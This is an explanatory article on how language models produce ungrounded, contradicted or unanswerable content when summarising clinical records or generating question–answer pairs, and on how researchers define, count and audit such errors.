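# Ungrounded answers in questions and summaries that language models generate from clinical records

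## What it means for an answer to be in the record

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use a patient's medical record to write a summary of a hospital stay, a short quiz on the plan for care at home, or an answer to a doctor's question about an old prescription. Some of what they write does not come from the record, although readers generally assume that it does. A model can produce a fluent, medically sensible sentence that has no basis in the notes it received, or a question that nobody could answer from those notes.

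The documents are mostly discharge summaries, discharge instructions, radiology reports, and the nursing notes, progress notes and test results in the longer chart. Clinicians write a discharge summary when a patient leaves the hospital. One section, the brief hospital course, gives other professionals a dense account of the stay. The discharge instructions address the patient in plainer language. A radiology report describes what a radiologist saw on a scan, often by comparison with earlier scans. Most of the public research uses MIMIC, a family of de-identified databases from one Boston hospital. For instance, *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) started from 331,793 MIMIC notes on 145,915 patients and had models turn the brief hospital course into a summary for the patient.

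Generated text can help patients, who often go home without understanding what happened to them. Hegselmann and colleagues cite interviews in which about 60% of patients could accurately describe their admission diagnosis and 44% could fully describe their follow-up appointments. A model can rewrite the notes in everyday words or, as the patient-education system PaniniQA does, ask the patient questions about them. Researchers also want models to write both questions and answers from the same document, because they need many such pairs to train and test other models. Models could also help with chart review, which is slow by hand. For *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had 25 clinicians check 13,290 statements against patients' charts, which took 1,618 hours. Doctors would like help with drafting, too. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the research group of the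 company Augnito, cites an estimate that physicians spend nearly two hours on electronic records for every hour of direct patient care.

### Grounded, ungrounded and contradicted statements

The source document is the note, report or set of notes that the model received and that someone judges its output against. A statement is grounded if the source document contains it or entails it, meaning that the statement must be true if the document is true. A statement is ungrounded if the document does not support it, even if it is true. A contradicted statement conflicts with the document. An omission is relevant information in the document that the output leaves out. A question is unanswerable if its answer is not in the document. The only grounded reply to such a question is to say that the answer is not there, which researchers call abstention.

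The same sentence can fall into a different category when the source document changes. For example, a summary might give a patient's new pacemaker rate as 50. Under the annotation guidelines of Hegselmann and colleagues, that number is unsupported if the hospital course contains no rate, and contradicted if it contains a rate of 40.

"In the record" always means in some particular document, and the choice of document affects which statements count as grounded. Hegselmann and colleagues treat the brief hospital course as the only source of truth about the patient, so that their annotators don't have to read the rest of the chart. By that standard, some of what doctors write in discharge instructions is ungrounded. The doctor may have known something that nobody wrote down, found it elsewhere in the chart, or changed the plan just before the patient left. Hegselmann and colleagues say that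 such sentences are common and usually not errors. Radiology reports raise the same difficulty, since a comparison with last year's scan is unsupported if the dataset doesn't include that scan.

Some of these statements turn out to be supported when they are checked against a longer source document. Chung and colleagues check each statement against all the notes they have on a patient and label it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. But a Not Addressed statement may be an invention or new information that a clinician wants to add to the record, and nobody can tell which from the chart alone.

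### Why absent from the record differs from false

If a note lists insulin among a patient's drugs and a model adds that insulin lowers blood sugar, the addition is true but ungrounded. A summary can also be grounded and still endanger the patient, for example by repeating a clinician's note of "no known drug allergies" when the patient is allergic to penicillin. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which treats everything in the chart as true. Charts contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated passages that clinicians have copied forward, and an error can remain in an old note after a newer note has corrected it.

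Research on summarisation adopted the source-based meaning of "hallucination". *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) applies the word to any summary with a span that the input document does not support, and *HALoGEN* (2025) counts unfaithful statements in a summary as hallucinated "even if factually correct". This can seem harsh, because a true addition could improve a summary, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) acknowledges, and a lay reader may need one. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, which covers cancer research rather than patients' records, suggests that human experts add background for lay readers and that an automated check then counts it as hallucination. Hegselmann and colleagues accept some additions that the notes do not support, namely general advice such as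 taking medicines as prescribed.

Medical papers often define hallucination by something other than whether the patient's record supports an answer. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. Their examples include a drug that does not exist, which is an error for any patient, and a prescription of amoxicillin that is an error because this patient's notes list a penicillin allergy. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* points out that such a broad definition covers potential harm as well as factual accuracy. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a study of chatbot answers about a hip disease, compares the answers with clinical guidelines and consensus statements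 and doesn't use patient records.

Some definitions are ambiguous between the two meanings. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts claims "unsupported by the input or medical knowledge". The insulin sentence fails if this means that a claim needs support from the note, but passes if support from medical knowledge is enough.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how "hallucination" widened from meaning text that is ungrounded in the input to meaning text that is simply unfactual. It gives healthcare as a field where models must often rely on background knowledge because there is no single authoritative source. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes the two meanings by the reference used to check the text, which seems right. When a model works from a patient's notes, the notes can serve as that reference, so the narrower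 meaning can be used. Mixing the meanings also makes results harder to combine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, did not pool the results of its sources, partly because they defined hallucination differently.

### Kinds of unsupported content

Unsupported content falls roughly into added facts, contradicted facts, unstated inferences and unrelated content.

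An added fact is a specific detail with no basis in the source document. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, tested several openly available models on a discharge report about a man with cancer of the oesophagus. One of them, Qwen2.5, gave his age as 45, although the report contained no age. Added facts are hard to catch because, as *CuraView* (2026) observes, a checker has no contradiction to find and can only flag the absence of evidence.

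Another model, Falcon, produced a contradicted fact when it wrote that the same man had received antibiotics for 24 hours. Staff had monitored him for more than 24 hours without antibiotics. In practice, the distinction between contradicted and added facts is less clear than the names suggest. Hegselmann and colleagues have a separate label for contradicted facts in their guidelines, but they use "unsupported condition" for a sentence that reports no blood clots in a leg where the ultrasound had found one. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) still uses the same set of labels. Chung and colleagues instead use Not Supported for both outright contradictions and statements with only partial support.

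Unrelated content has no connection with the source document at all, and is probably the easiest kind for a reader to spot.

Unstated inferences cause most of the disagreement about whether an answer is in the record. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) studied summaries of everyday conversations. In one conversation, two people argue over who will collect a child from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary referred to "their son", though neither speaker had called the child that. Ferracane and colleagues call this circumstantial inference. They consider it reasonable enough in small talk but warn that inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar is more consequential.

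Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, apply a strict rule that counts inferred diagnoses, treatments or patient attributes as hallucinations unless the source record explicitly supports them. *Beyond Literal Summarization* argues for a more lenient rule for notes that a model drafts from a conversation between doctor and patient. Of its five tiers of claims, direct statements, paraphrases (including a drug's generic name in place of its brand name) and reasonable clinical inferences count as supported, while speculation without any basis and contradictions count as hallucinated. So a note may list a probable stomach ulcer for a patient who describes burning stomach pain and antacid use, but it may not contain a drug, dose, frequency or duration without an equivalent in the conversation. The mean hallucination rate for the same notes fell from 35% to 9% when the language model judging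 them switched from the strict rule to the lenient one.

The lenient argument has force, because a doctor's note that only transcribed the conversation would be a poor note. But the lenient rule also accepts statements that look very much like additions. The judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", a referral to a stomach specialist that the doctor had never brought up, because guidelines recommend it. The referral is good practice, but it is ungrounded as a statement of what this doctor planned. The sample note printed with the paper also gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year is one pack a day for a year. The patient had mentioned smoking for about fifteen years but not how many cigarettes, so what looks like a translation into medical language contains an invented quantity.

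Strict readers can also make mistakes. Kim and colleagues reproduce a case in which a patient denied any edema, meaning swelling from trapped fluid, and the summary said she denied leg swelling. They mark leg swelling as a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body. But a patient with no edema anywhere has none in her legs, so the summary follows from the note. A useful test is entailment, which counts an inference as grounded if it follows from the document alone. An inference that needs outside medical knowledge is better labelled as unstated than grouped with invented ages.

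Some authors also count omissions as hallucinations. Das and colleagues call them "faithfulness hallucinations" and give the example of a summary that left out the repeat liver tests the patient needed. *Large language models in healthcare* includes "clinically consequential omission" among its types of hallucination, arguing that a missing contraindication may do as much harm as a fabricated fact. The harm may well be comparable, but the two faults need different checks. A reviewer finds ungrounded statements by checking each statement in the output against the source, and finds omissions by checking whether the contents of the source appear in the output. An empty summary omits everything but contains no ungrounded statements. Wu and colleagues count the two faults separately, and *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of generated discharge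 instructions, defines them separately.

### An invented discharge instruction

The following instruction is made up, as are the six question–answer pairs that a model might generate from it.

> You came to the hospital because of shortness of breath and swelling in both legs. Your heart failure had become worse, and we gave you furosemide through a vein to remove the extra fluid. At home, take furosemide by mouth every morning. Weigh yourself every day, and call the clinic if you gain more than three pounds in two days. See your cardiologist in one week for a blood test to check your potassium.

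| | Question | Generated answer | Classification and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did you come to the hospital? | Shortness of breath and swelling in both legs. | Grounded. The opening sentence contains the answer. |
| 2 | How does furosemide remove fluid? | It makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. | Ungrounded: added fact. The answer is true general knowledge, but nothing about kidneys appears in the instruction. |
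| 3 | How much furosemide should you take each morning? | 40 mg. | Ungrounded: added fact. The dose is plausible, and the instruction contains no dose. |
| 4 | How often should you weigh yourself? | Once a week. | Contradicted. The instruction is to do so every day. |
| 5 | Why should you weigh yourself? | A quick gain can mean that fluid is building up again. | Unstated inference. The fluid and the weighing are both there; the link between them comes from medical knowledge. |
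| 6 | How should you care for your surgical wound? | Keep it clean and dry. | Ungrounded: unrelated content. The patient had no operation. |

Pairs 2 and 3 get the same label but carry very different risks. Learning what the kidneys do does a patient no harm, but a patient whose doctor prescribed 20 mg would learn the wrong dose. The document can't answer the questions in pairs 2, 3 and 6, so rewording the answers wouldn't fix those pairs. It can answer question 4, but the answer given is wrong. Pair 5 would pass under the rule in *Beyond Literal Summarization* but fail under Piya and Beheshti's rule.

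The answer in Pair 1 is grounded in the record but could still be false. If only the left leg was swollen and the clinician wrote "both" by mistake, the answer would misinform the patient. Also, none of the pairs mentions the cardiology visit or the potassium test, and checking each pair separately would not reveal that omission.

A patient who gets question 3 in a quiz may think they missed an explanation that nobody gave. In a draft for clinicians, an invented detail looks like any other. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan whose model, during testing, sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the source record. The developers instructed the model to add no new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. They now display the patient's vital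 signs directly, without the model. The damage is less visible in a test set. If pair 3 serves as a reference answer, a model that guesses 40 mg gets the point, while one that correctly answers that the document contains no dose loses it.

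## How unsupported content is counted

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026). Some of that spread comes from differences in model quality, but researchers also count different units, check summaries against different documents, and disagree about which faults to include and how much a model may infer. Any of these choices can change the rate for the same output several-fold.

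### Sentences, claims and whole documents

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.47% of sentences were unsupported. A clinician who has to sign a note probably cares more about the share of notes that contain an error. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being unsupported, the probability that a 30-sentence document had no unsupported sentences would be 0.9853^30, or about 0.64, so about 36% of such documents would contain at least one.

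Errors usually aren't independent. A model that gets a drug wrong in the history may repeat the mistake in the medication list and the plan. This clustering doesn't change the average number of unsupported sentences per document, which is 30 × 0.0147, or 0.44. The share of documents affected is that average divided by the mean number of unsupported sentences in an affected document. If each affected document has one unsupported sentence, 44% of documents are affected. If each has three, the share is about 15%. If all 30 sentences in each affected document are unsupported, the share is 1.47%, the same as the sentence rate.

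Unsupported content clusters mildly in some sets of real notes and strongly in others. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 40 reference notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor–patient conversations with expert notes. The clinicians confirmed that 102 of the 1,878 sentences (5.4%) were unsupported. With about 47 sentences per note, 37 of the 40 notes would be expected to contain at least one unsupported sentence if the errors were independent, but 32 did. Errors clustered much more in an audit of Spanish rehabilitation reports by Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026), *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*. In three reports that GPT-5.2 wrote from a single prompt, 6.3% of phrases were unsupported, but the median report had a rate of about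 1.5%, so one report must contain most of the 16 unsupported phrases.

Document rates can get so close to 100% that they are no longer useful for comparison. When Gupta and colleagues ran a model judge over 1,446 notes from a commercial note-writing system, it found at least one unsupported sentence in 86% of them. It's better to report both rates. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (2026) reports both, along with a second document rate that counts only notes in which more than 5% of claims lack support.

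A sentence can contain several claims. "She takes 40 mg of furosemide every morning for heart failure" contains four: a drug, a dose, a time and a reason. If only the dose is missing from the notes, the whole sentence counts as unsupported, but only one of its four claims does. Chung and colleagues split the same hospital-course narratives into 4,182 sentences and, separately, into 9,108 claims.

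Messy clinical prose is easier to check when it is split into claims rather than sentences. About a fifth of the sentences from human-written narratives were fragments, instructions or questions that nobody could mark as supported or unsupported, compared with 0.4% of the claims. But splitting text into claims can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and the model that split it paired a test with the wrong condition, producing the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye.

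A question–answer pair consists of a question and the claims in its answer, and it fails if the question is unanswerable or any part of the answer is ungrounded. The share of documents with at least one failed pair can also be much higher than the share of pairs that fail. If 5% of pairs fail, independently of one another, and a model writes ten pairs per document, about 40% of documents will contain at least one failed pair.

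### Which documents count as the source

Chung and colleagues compared narratives by doctors with narratives by a model, but the doctors had information that the model lacked. The version of MIMIC used in the study has notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but not notes from other wards or from clinics. The doctors had seen those missing notes and talked to the patients, while the model had seen only the notes in the dataset. Reviewers checked both texts against the notes in the dataset, so the comparison of support rates favours the model.

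In the Spanish audit, Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues found that 22.6% of phrases in human-written reports were unsupported, compared with 1.4% to 11.1% for three ways of prompting GPT-5.2. The reviewers checked everything against the progress notes. As with discharge instructions, the doctors may have drawn on information that nobody wrote down, so the 22.6% doesn't measure how often they made things up.

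Checking statements against the whole chart fixes some of this. Chung and colleagues found that their automated checker agreed better with clinicians when it searched all of a patient's admissions instead of only the current one. But this also brings in more outdated notes, and if the model never received the older notes, finding its statement there only shows that the statement happened to be correct. A fair test of a model checks its statements against only the records it received. Searching the rest of the chart for the statements that fail is still useful, because it separates those supported elsewhere from those with no support at all.

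### What goes into the error count

*Beyond human ears* (2025), a commentary on AI note-writing, points out that published hallucination rates also depend on whether they include omissions. Audits of question–answer pairs can have a similar problem when they use one "incorrect" class for both an answer that leaves out one of the patient's three drugs and an answer that invents a fourth. Without a breakdown, the size of that class is only an upper limit on the number of ungrounded answers.

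In the ACI-Bench review, 32 of the 40 notes contained at least one unsupported sentence, and all 40 left out at least one fact from the conversation that belonged in the note. Combining unsupported content and omissions into one class would therefore count every note as incorrect. The two percentages can't be added, because Gupta and colleagues count unsupported content per sentence of the note and omissions per fact in the conversation (368 of 2,062, or 17.8%).

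### Literal and inference-aware scoring

The April 2026 study *Beyond Literal Summarization* shows most clearly how the strictness of the judging criteria affects the measured rate of unsupported content. A language model wrote a structured visit note from each of 100 anonymised transcripts of doctor–patient conversations in cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, family medicine and other specialties. A model judge then extracted the claims in every note and compared them with facts from the transcript, once under each of two sets of instructions. The paper names neither model.

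The judge was first instructed to flag anything the conversation did not directly state, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When the judge was given the lenient rule, which allows reasonable clinical inferences, the mean fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

However, the two runs differed in more than their tolerance for inference. In the second run, the judge also received entries from standard catalogues of clinical terms, diagnoses and drug names, and it had to label content a hallucination only as a last resort. It could look for evidence anywhere in the extracted facts, whereas in the first run it looked only in the matching section. In the first run, a plan that mentioned the patient's penicillin allergy could therefore fail because the allergy was listed under the history.

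The fall from 35% to 9% reflects rewording as well as inference. The judge changed its verdict on ten of the 15 example claims printed in the paper. Five of those ten only change the wording, such as "emesis" for vomiting, or lisinopril for Zestril, which is the same drug. These claims follow from the transcript, so an entailment rule would pass them. The 35% comes from literal matching, which is harsher than what most people would mean by strict grading.

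Piya and Beheshti say their strict rule is meant to reduce confirmation bias. A reviewer who knows how doctors usually treat a condition may believe the notes mention that treatment when they don't.

A looser rule can also accept inferences that are wrong. In its labelling guidelines, Abridge, a company whose software writes visit notes, describes a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The note refers to diabetes, which Abridge classes as a reasonable inference. It usually is, but doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome, so the inference could put diabetes in the chart of a patient who doesn't have it. Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

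*Beyond Literal Summarization* responds with a set of claims that must fail however plausible they are, including any drug, dose, test or procedure that nobody mentioned. The paper also reports that the lenient judge still rejected the two outright fabrications among its examples, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides.

That is thin support, and neither fabrication appears in the sample note printed with the paper. But the note does give the patient's age as 54, which nobody says in the transcript, and it suggests considering an upper endoscopy, which the doctor never raised. The endoscopy should count as unsupported under the rule, but the paper doesn't report whether the judge flagged it. The rule also doesn't help with the metformin case, because it allows any diagnosis that the judge considers inferable.

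The results also call for caution because all the contributors work at Augnito Research, and the paper doesn't give the number of annotators, their agreement with each other, or any margin of error. Similar averages also don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. A judge that flags 9% of claims and people who flag 10% could have no flagged claim in common. The study makes a good case that literal matching inflates the rate, but its evidence that the lenient judge picks out the right claims is much weaker.

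Labeling inferences separately is a simple way around the dispute. Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues sorted 1,190 phrases from ten reports into supported (71.3%), reasonably deducible (19.7%) and hallucinated (9.0%). Readers can therefore calculate an error rate of 28.7% if deductions count as errors, or 9.0% if they don't. Excluding deductions also widens the gap between the model's reports and the human ones, from 27% versus 34% to 4.5% versus 22.6%.

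Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, recommend the same separation. Their own raters worked without it when they scored 31 summaries of phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Some summaries recorded a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. In another, the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, from a patient's cirrhosis and altered mental state. Raters counted both as hallucinations, although they generally found such inferences clinically reasonable. Wrenn and colleagues therefore treat their hallucination score as a possible worst case.

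### How far reviewers agree

Two careful reviewers with the same rule will still flag different sentences. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the reviewers agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on if each flagged items at random at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

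Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 sentences. Both flag the same 8 as unsupported, and each flags 4 more that the other passes. They agree on those 8 and on the 84 that neither flags, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.92. Each flags 12%, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.12² + 0.88², or about 0.79, and kappa is about 0.62. Although the reviewers agree on 92% of all sentences, they agree on only half of the 16 that either of them flagged. The published rate could be 8%, 12% or 16%, depending on whether a sentence counts as unsupported when both reviewers flag it, when one particular reviewer does, or when either does.

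Recent figures for unsupported content in clinical text vary a lot. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians label the sentences in model-written summaries of 46 documents. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a model judge labelled claims by checking them against the quotations offered as evidence.

| Study | Text | Items | Unsupported items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
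| Bedi and colleagues | Visit summaries | 465 sentences | 32 and 28, by reviewer | 0.79 |
| Bedi and colleagues | Hospital-course summaries | 228 sentences | 12 and 6, by reviewer | 0.42 |
| Bedi and colleagues | Radiology summaries | 79 sentences | 3 and 2, by reviewer | 0.79 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Reference visit notes | Sentences of 10 notes | 4.7% on first review | 0.41 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Claims with quotations | 70 pairs | 40 only partly supported or worse, by the model judge | 0.81 to 0.86 |

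The two clinicians agreed on about 96% of the sentences in the hospital-course summaries, but one flagged 5.3% as unsupported and the other 2.6%, with only 4 flagged sentences in common. The choice of statistic can hide this disagreement. F1, a score for how well two sets of labels overlap, is 0.98 for supported sentences and 0.44 for unsupported ones. The high kappa for radiology depends on two sentences that both clinicians flagged.

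The agreement figures for *Verifiable by Construction* are high partly because more than half of the pairs in the sample were faulty, so chance agreement was low and the reviewers had many faults to agree about. We can infer little from these figures about an ordinary audit, in which reviewers look for a few faulty sentences among hundreds of good ones.

Reviewers also miss unsupported content. In the ACI-Bench review, the first pass found 44 unsupported sentences. A clinician then ruled on every disagreement between those labels and a model judge, and the total rose to 102, raising the rate from 2.3% to 5.4%. The clinician could see the judge's output, so some of the increase may come from deferring to it. Agreement on whole notes was ten out of ten, but this is easy to achieve when most notes contain an error.

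Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label every statement. Agreement on claims from the model-written narratives was 88.5%, but it dropped to 34% on claims that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported, or 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa's. Part of the drop is automatic, because this subset excludes every claim that all three clinicians passed. Still, one clinician's flag is a poor guide to how the other two will label the claim.

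### Uncertainty in small audits

When an audit finds no unsupported content in n items, the true rate may still be above zero, and its usual 95% upper bound is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which a sample of n items would have no unsupported content only 5% of the time, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives roughly 3/n. For example, finding no unsupported content in 100 sentences is compatible with a true rate of 3% per sentence. At that rate, about 60% of 30-sentence documents would contain an error.

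The same arithmetic applies when Bedi and colleagues set thresholds for flagging omissions. They want 95% confidence that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions escape review. That takes at least 19 documents, even if no omissions escape review in any of them, because 0.85^19 is just under 0.05 and 0.85^18 is just over. A small sample also leaves a wide range when errors are found. In the ACI-Bench review, 32 of 40 notes were affected, which gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 90% for the share of notes affected.

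These bounds also assume that errors are independent, and they are weaker when errors cluster. If an audit finds no errors in 300 sentences from ten documents, the sentence error rate is probably below 1%, assuming independence. But if errors tend to affect whole documents, the sample is effectively ten items, and the audit rules out only rates above about 26%.

A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per document and ρ is the correlation between items in the same document. The Spanish audit has 119 phrases per report on average. Even with a correlation of 0.05, its 1,190 phrases carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. The audit's 22.6% rate for human-written reports comes from only two reports, so it is a very poor guide to how other doctors write.

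## Generating questions that the record can answer

A question–answer pair can fail because the record can't answer the question, and a quiz full of such questions teaches a patient very little.

The simplest way to generate questions is to give a model the document and ask for a certain number of them. In *PaniniQA*, Cai, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave discharge instructions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and asked it to "Generate N questions to help the patient understand crucial medical events" in them.

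That request doesn't limit the questions to ones the discharge instruction can answer, and its wording even encourages questions that it can't. Understanding a medical event usually means knowing how or why it happened, and discharge instructions contain few explanations. For one patient, GPT-3.5 wrote "How does cardiac catheterization help treat a heart attack?" (Catheterization means threading a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart.) A cardiologist could answer this in a sentence or two, but the patient's instruction doesn't answer it. Cai and colleagues give it as an example of an unsuitable question, and "What was the probable cause of your chest pain?" as an example of a suitable one.

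The number of questions requested may matter too. The made-up furosemide instruction contains about ten facts, so a model asked for twenty questions about it must either repeat itself or go beyond the text. But a high quota can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 still went beyond the text when Cai and colleagues requested only "at least four" questions per instruction in their evaluation.

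### Starting from the answer

To prevent ungrounded answers, PaniniQA first picks an answer from the instruction and then generates a question to match it, instead of starting with the question.

The system treats two parts of the instruction differently. In the part that recounts the hospital visit, one model marks the words that name medical events, using 11 types such as symptom, disease, procedure and test result. A second model predicts whether one of six relations, such as a disease causing a symptom, holds between a pair of events. Physicians wrote question templates for these relations. If the text links chest pain to a heart attack, the system fills a template with one event and keeps the other as the expected answer. Five medical students annotated 458 MIMIC discharge notes to train the two models.

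In the part about medicines and aftercare, an existing tool finds details such as doses, frequencies, durations and appointments. The system blanks out a detail, and GPT-3.5 turns the sentence with the blank into an ordinary question. For example, "take furosemide by mouth every ____" might become "How often should you take furosemide?" Cai and colleagues didn't want to show patients the blank because patients could fill it by matching strings, without understanding the text. The question about the dose could only arise if the rewriting went wrong, since the furosemide instruction has no dose to blank out.

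The guarantee is weaker for questions about relations, because both events are in the text but the link between them may not be. On the test notes, the best relation model had a precision of 74%, so the annotators had not marked about a quarter of the links it predicted. A question about what caused a patient's dizziness, with a drug as its expected answer, is ungrounded if the instruction mentions the drug and the dizziness but never connects them. Mistakes in finding events also affect the questions. The system once mistook the symptom "swelling in your throat" for a disease and produced an improper question from it.

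Cai and colleagues compared the questions that GPT-3.5, the guided system and a medical student wrote about 30 synthetic discharge instructions. A model had written the instructions from MIMIC hospital courses, and physicians had reviewed them. The student wrote an average of 7.5 questions per instruction, GPT-3.5 wrote 6.2 and the guided system wrote 6.1. Two physicians and a medical student commented on the generated questions. Thirty lay readers tried five versions of the system, each with a different discharge instruction, and afterwards filled in blanks about the instruction from memory.

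| Questions from | Feedback on the reader's answers | Blanks filled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, bare request | Yes | 74.1% |
| Guided system | Yes | 88.3% |
| Medical student | Yes | 92.7% |
| Medical student | No | 80.6% |

Readers remembered more after the student's questions without feedback than after GPT-3.5's questions with feedback. They also ranked GPT-3.5's questions lowest for appropriateness and helpfulness. Cai and colleagues attributed this to the "many" questions about content that was not in the instruction. The three medical reviewers agreed that GPT-3.5's questions tended to be about things patients don't need to know, and that some had no answer in the instruction. For example, one question was about what to expect at a follow-up visit, which the instruction didn't describe.

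Cai and colleagues don't report how many questions were unanswerable, so the human evidence is no more precise than "many" and "sometimes". The recall scores measure this only indirectly. A medical student chose the blanks, and the guided system had learned from medical students which events matter, so its advantage is partly due to covering the tested topics better.

Only GPT-4 scored answerability itself, rating on a five-point scale whether the instruction contained the answers. Like the readers, it rated the guided system above the bare request. But every source of questions scored close to 4 or higher, including the one with "many" questions outside the text. A model judge may be good enough to rank two methods, but I couldn't tell from its scores how often either one fails.

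The reviewers thought an unanswerable question could still be worth asking. One question GPT-3.5 generated was about how to look after a stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The instruction didn't cover this, but the physicians said they would ask the question anyway because it might motivate patients to take better care of themselves. That works when a physician is there to discuss the answer. In PaniniQA, a model evaluates the patient's reply, and for a question like this it has only its general knowledge to rely on.

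### Templates with a verification step

In *EHRTutor*, a follow-up project with several of the same authors, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) dropped the event-finding models. They argued that small models trained on so few notes generalise badly, and that some of the resulting questions may have no answer. Instead they gave GPT-4 template questions about tests, medicines, complications and follow-up. A second step checks that the answer to each question can be verified from the discharge instruction. This is meant to catch questions about, for example, the patient's job, habits or family history, which may be worth asking but can't be answered from the instruction.

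The templates alone would not limit the questions to those the text can answer. Several require general medical knowledge, such as what a test is for, whether a medicine has side effects, and whether it interacts with the patient's other medicines. An instruction that only tells the patient to take furosemide answers none of these. Keeping the questions answerable from the text therefore depends mostly on the verification step, but Zhang and colleagues compared only the whole system with a plain GPT-4 prompt, so the effect of verification alone is unknown.

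Two medical students gave EHRTutor's questions an average relevance score of 4.85 out of 5. Two model judges, GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave them 4.80 and gave the plain prompt's questions 3.60. Relevance is a looser standard than answerability, as one of the paper's examples shows. A discharge instruction mentioned an aspirin allergy, and GPT-4 with the plain prompt asked the patient to name their allergies. When the simulated patient answered peanuts, GPT-4 replied, "You're not allergic to peanuts but to aspirin."

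The question is relevant, and a checker that searches the instruction for allergies will find a matching passage. But the instruction shows only that the patient has one allergy, not that they have no others, so it can't prove the answer "peanuts" wrong. The model treated a partial list as complete and told someone who may have a dangerous allergy that they don't. The question "Which allergy does your discharge instruction mention?" would have been answerable from the instruction. Zhang and colleagues warn that EHRTutor itself can make a similar mistake by marking patients wrong when they report symptoms that the instruction leaves out.

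*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) and *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), two later projects with overlapping authors, rely on experts to write comprehension questions for real discharge notes. Under their guidelines, a question's relevance depends on whether the note covers its subject. Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write questions for 10,000 synthetic notes. They used 2,000 of these notes to train a tutoring chatbot, rewarding it when a simulated patient did well on the questions after a conversation. If a question couldn't be answered from the note, the simulated patient could learn the answer from the chatbot only if the chatbot added something that wasn't in the note, so the reward would favour ungrounded teaching.

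### Questions about radiology reports

In *Give me Some Hard Questions*, Bai, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) generated questions to train a system that answers doctors' questions about radiology reports. The system must also learn when to abstain, so they wanted some questions to be unanswerable. Their figures show how often a model's questions go beyond the document, but for this reason they are not failure rates.

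The benchmark was RadQA, a dataset of 3,074 questions that physicians wrote about 1,009 MIMIC radiology reports. The physicians saw the referral, which gives the reason for the scan, but not the radiologist's findings, so some of their questions have no answer in the report.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write three questions about each of 64 reports, using several prompts. In the direct prompt, they requested questions that a medical professional would want the examination to address. In a second prompt, they added that the questions must "not contain any words from the radiology report". In a two-step version, GPT-4o first summarised the report under five headings, such as symptoms and areas examined, and then wrote questions from the summary alone. At the second step, it therefore had roughly the same information as the RadQA physicians, who knew why the patient needed a scan but not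 much about the result.

The table groups the questions by whether they had an answer and by whether they shared words with the report (lexical overlap), not counting common words like "the".

| Source of questions | Answerable, with overlap | Answerable, no overlap | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.8% | 29.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 57.8% | 4.2% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o, varied opening words | 50.8% | 3.9% | 45.3% |
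| GPT-4o, avoiding the report's words | 43.2% | 20.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o, summary first | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.7% |
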